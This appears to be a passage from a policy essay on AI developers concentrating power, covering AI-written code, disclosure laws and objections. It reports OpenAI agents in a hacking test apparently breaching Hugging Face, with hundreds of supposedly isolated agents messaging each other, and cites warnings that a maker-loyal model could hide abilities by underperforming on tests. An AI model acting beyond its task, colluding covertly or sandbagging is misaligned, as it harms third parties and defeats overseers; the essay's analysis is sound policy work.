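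AI also does a growing share of the work inside the developers. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. The hidden-loyalty scenario requires a company where no human researcher would notice a change to the training. By these figures, Anthropic is moving in that direction but is still a long way from it.

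Developers can also know less about their own models than the scenarios assume. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Ball cites the episode as evidence that agents can act beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators did not expect or authorise.

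Once a developer does know, it may control when others find out. OpenAI told Australia in September 2026 about a breach it had learned of in August. Such a delay is far from a coup, but it shows a government depending on a company for information it would want to know.

### What outsiders can see

Outside evaluators sometimes learn a great deal. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* of the Hugging Face attack that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But the victim had already made the attack public. A hidden loyalty might produce no incident until it was too late, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a model loyal to its maker could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities.

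When they wrote in April 2025, no law required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It obliges the largest developers to:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally
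- say, when they release a new model, how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about such risks.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

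The California act gives officials their first regular view of models that the public can't use, but through the developer's own summary. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to admit an independent auditor. They also don't have to notify other countries, so Australia would not have learned of a breach through the act. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers mass casualties or very large losses from weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes or models that escape control. It would not cover an executive who used an internal model to plan a lawful but overwhelming political campaign.

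Davidson and colleagues would go further. They want developers to report who uses their strongest models, for what purposes and with how much computing power, and to publish the specification each model is trained to follow. Auditors would examine training data, code and records of how staff changed the code. Where publication would be dangerous, the developer would instead inform many of its employees, government officials, expert bodies and legislators from every major party. The usage reports could expose an executive quietly using a large share of the company's chips, which a summary of the model's risks would not.

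### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that no lead lasts long enough to become political power, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Davidson and colleagues reply that a lead of a few months may soon matter much more. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, software improvements alone will produce as much AI progress as the previous three years. About three years separated GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, from ChatGPT. But this is one researcher's estimate, and it assumes full automation. At Anthropic, people still led most of the research in August 2026.

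Other trends favour followers. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of a leading model grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the computation needed to match a given level of performance falls to a third. If a leading model costs $100 million to train this year, next year's leader will cost about $250 million, but a follower could then match this year's model for about $33 million. The number of organisations training models near the frontier rose from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. Davidson and colleagues still expect rising costs and automated research to reduce the number of leaders. They consider the evidence for wider competition weaker, but they don't show how they weighed it against the evidence for concentration.

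Open-weight models reduce an informational lead but not a lead in computing power, because the company with the most chips could still run the most copies even if everyone had the same model. If the scenarios come true in a world of open models, that would be evidence that computing power or capital matters more than information.

Another objection is that AI can inform citizens as well as mislead them. 80,000 Hours accepts that competition might give ordinary people ever better assistants, and that AI might make governments more transparent or help large groups work out what they want. A voter could ask three assistants from different companies about the Apex merger and notice that one disagreed. But people may not bother to check, and all three assistants might share the same bias if only a few companies remained. Whether AI informs people more than it misleads them would depend on how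 many independent assistants they use.

Secrecy may also protect the public. A model that finds flaws in hospital software would be as useful to criminals as to hospitals, and one that could design a biological weapon should probably not be public at all. Ball doesn't want any company or small group of companies to control the economy, or a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands of others. 80,000 Hours adds that a single developer would have no rivals to race against and so might be more careful about safety. But it also says that regulation and agreements between countries could reduce these dangers, and that a struggle to become the only developer might lead companies to take more risks.

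Davidson and colleagues propose a compromise that varies with the capability. Defenders of critical systems would receive hacking tools first, several public bodies would oversee weapons research, and strategic advice would go to as many people as possible. A developer can also reveal that a model has a dangerous skill without letting anyone use it. Knowledge of the skill is nonrival, so the developer loses little by sharing it with a legislature, although the announcement may encourage rivals or thieves to pursue the skill.

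Efforts to prevent a seizure of power could also backfire. 80,000 Hours points out that publicity may prompt ambitious people to attempt one, and that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. If every developer reported its secrets to a single agency, that agency would know more about unreleased AI than any company. This is a reason to send the reports to the opposition as well as to the government.
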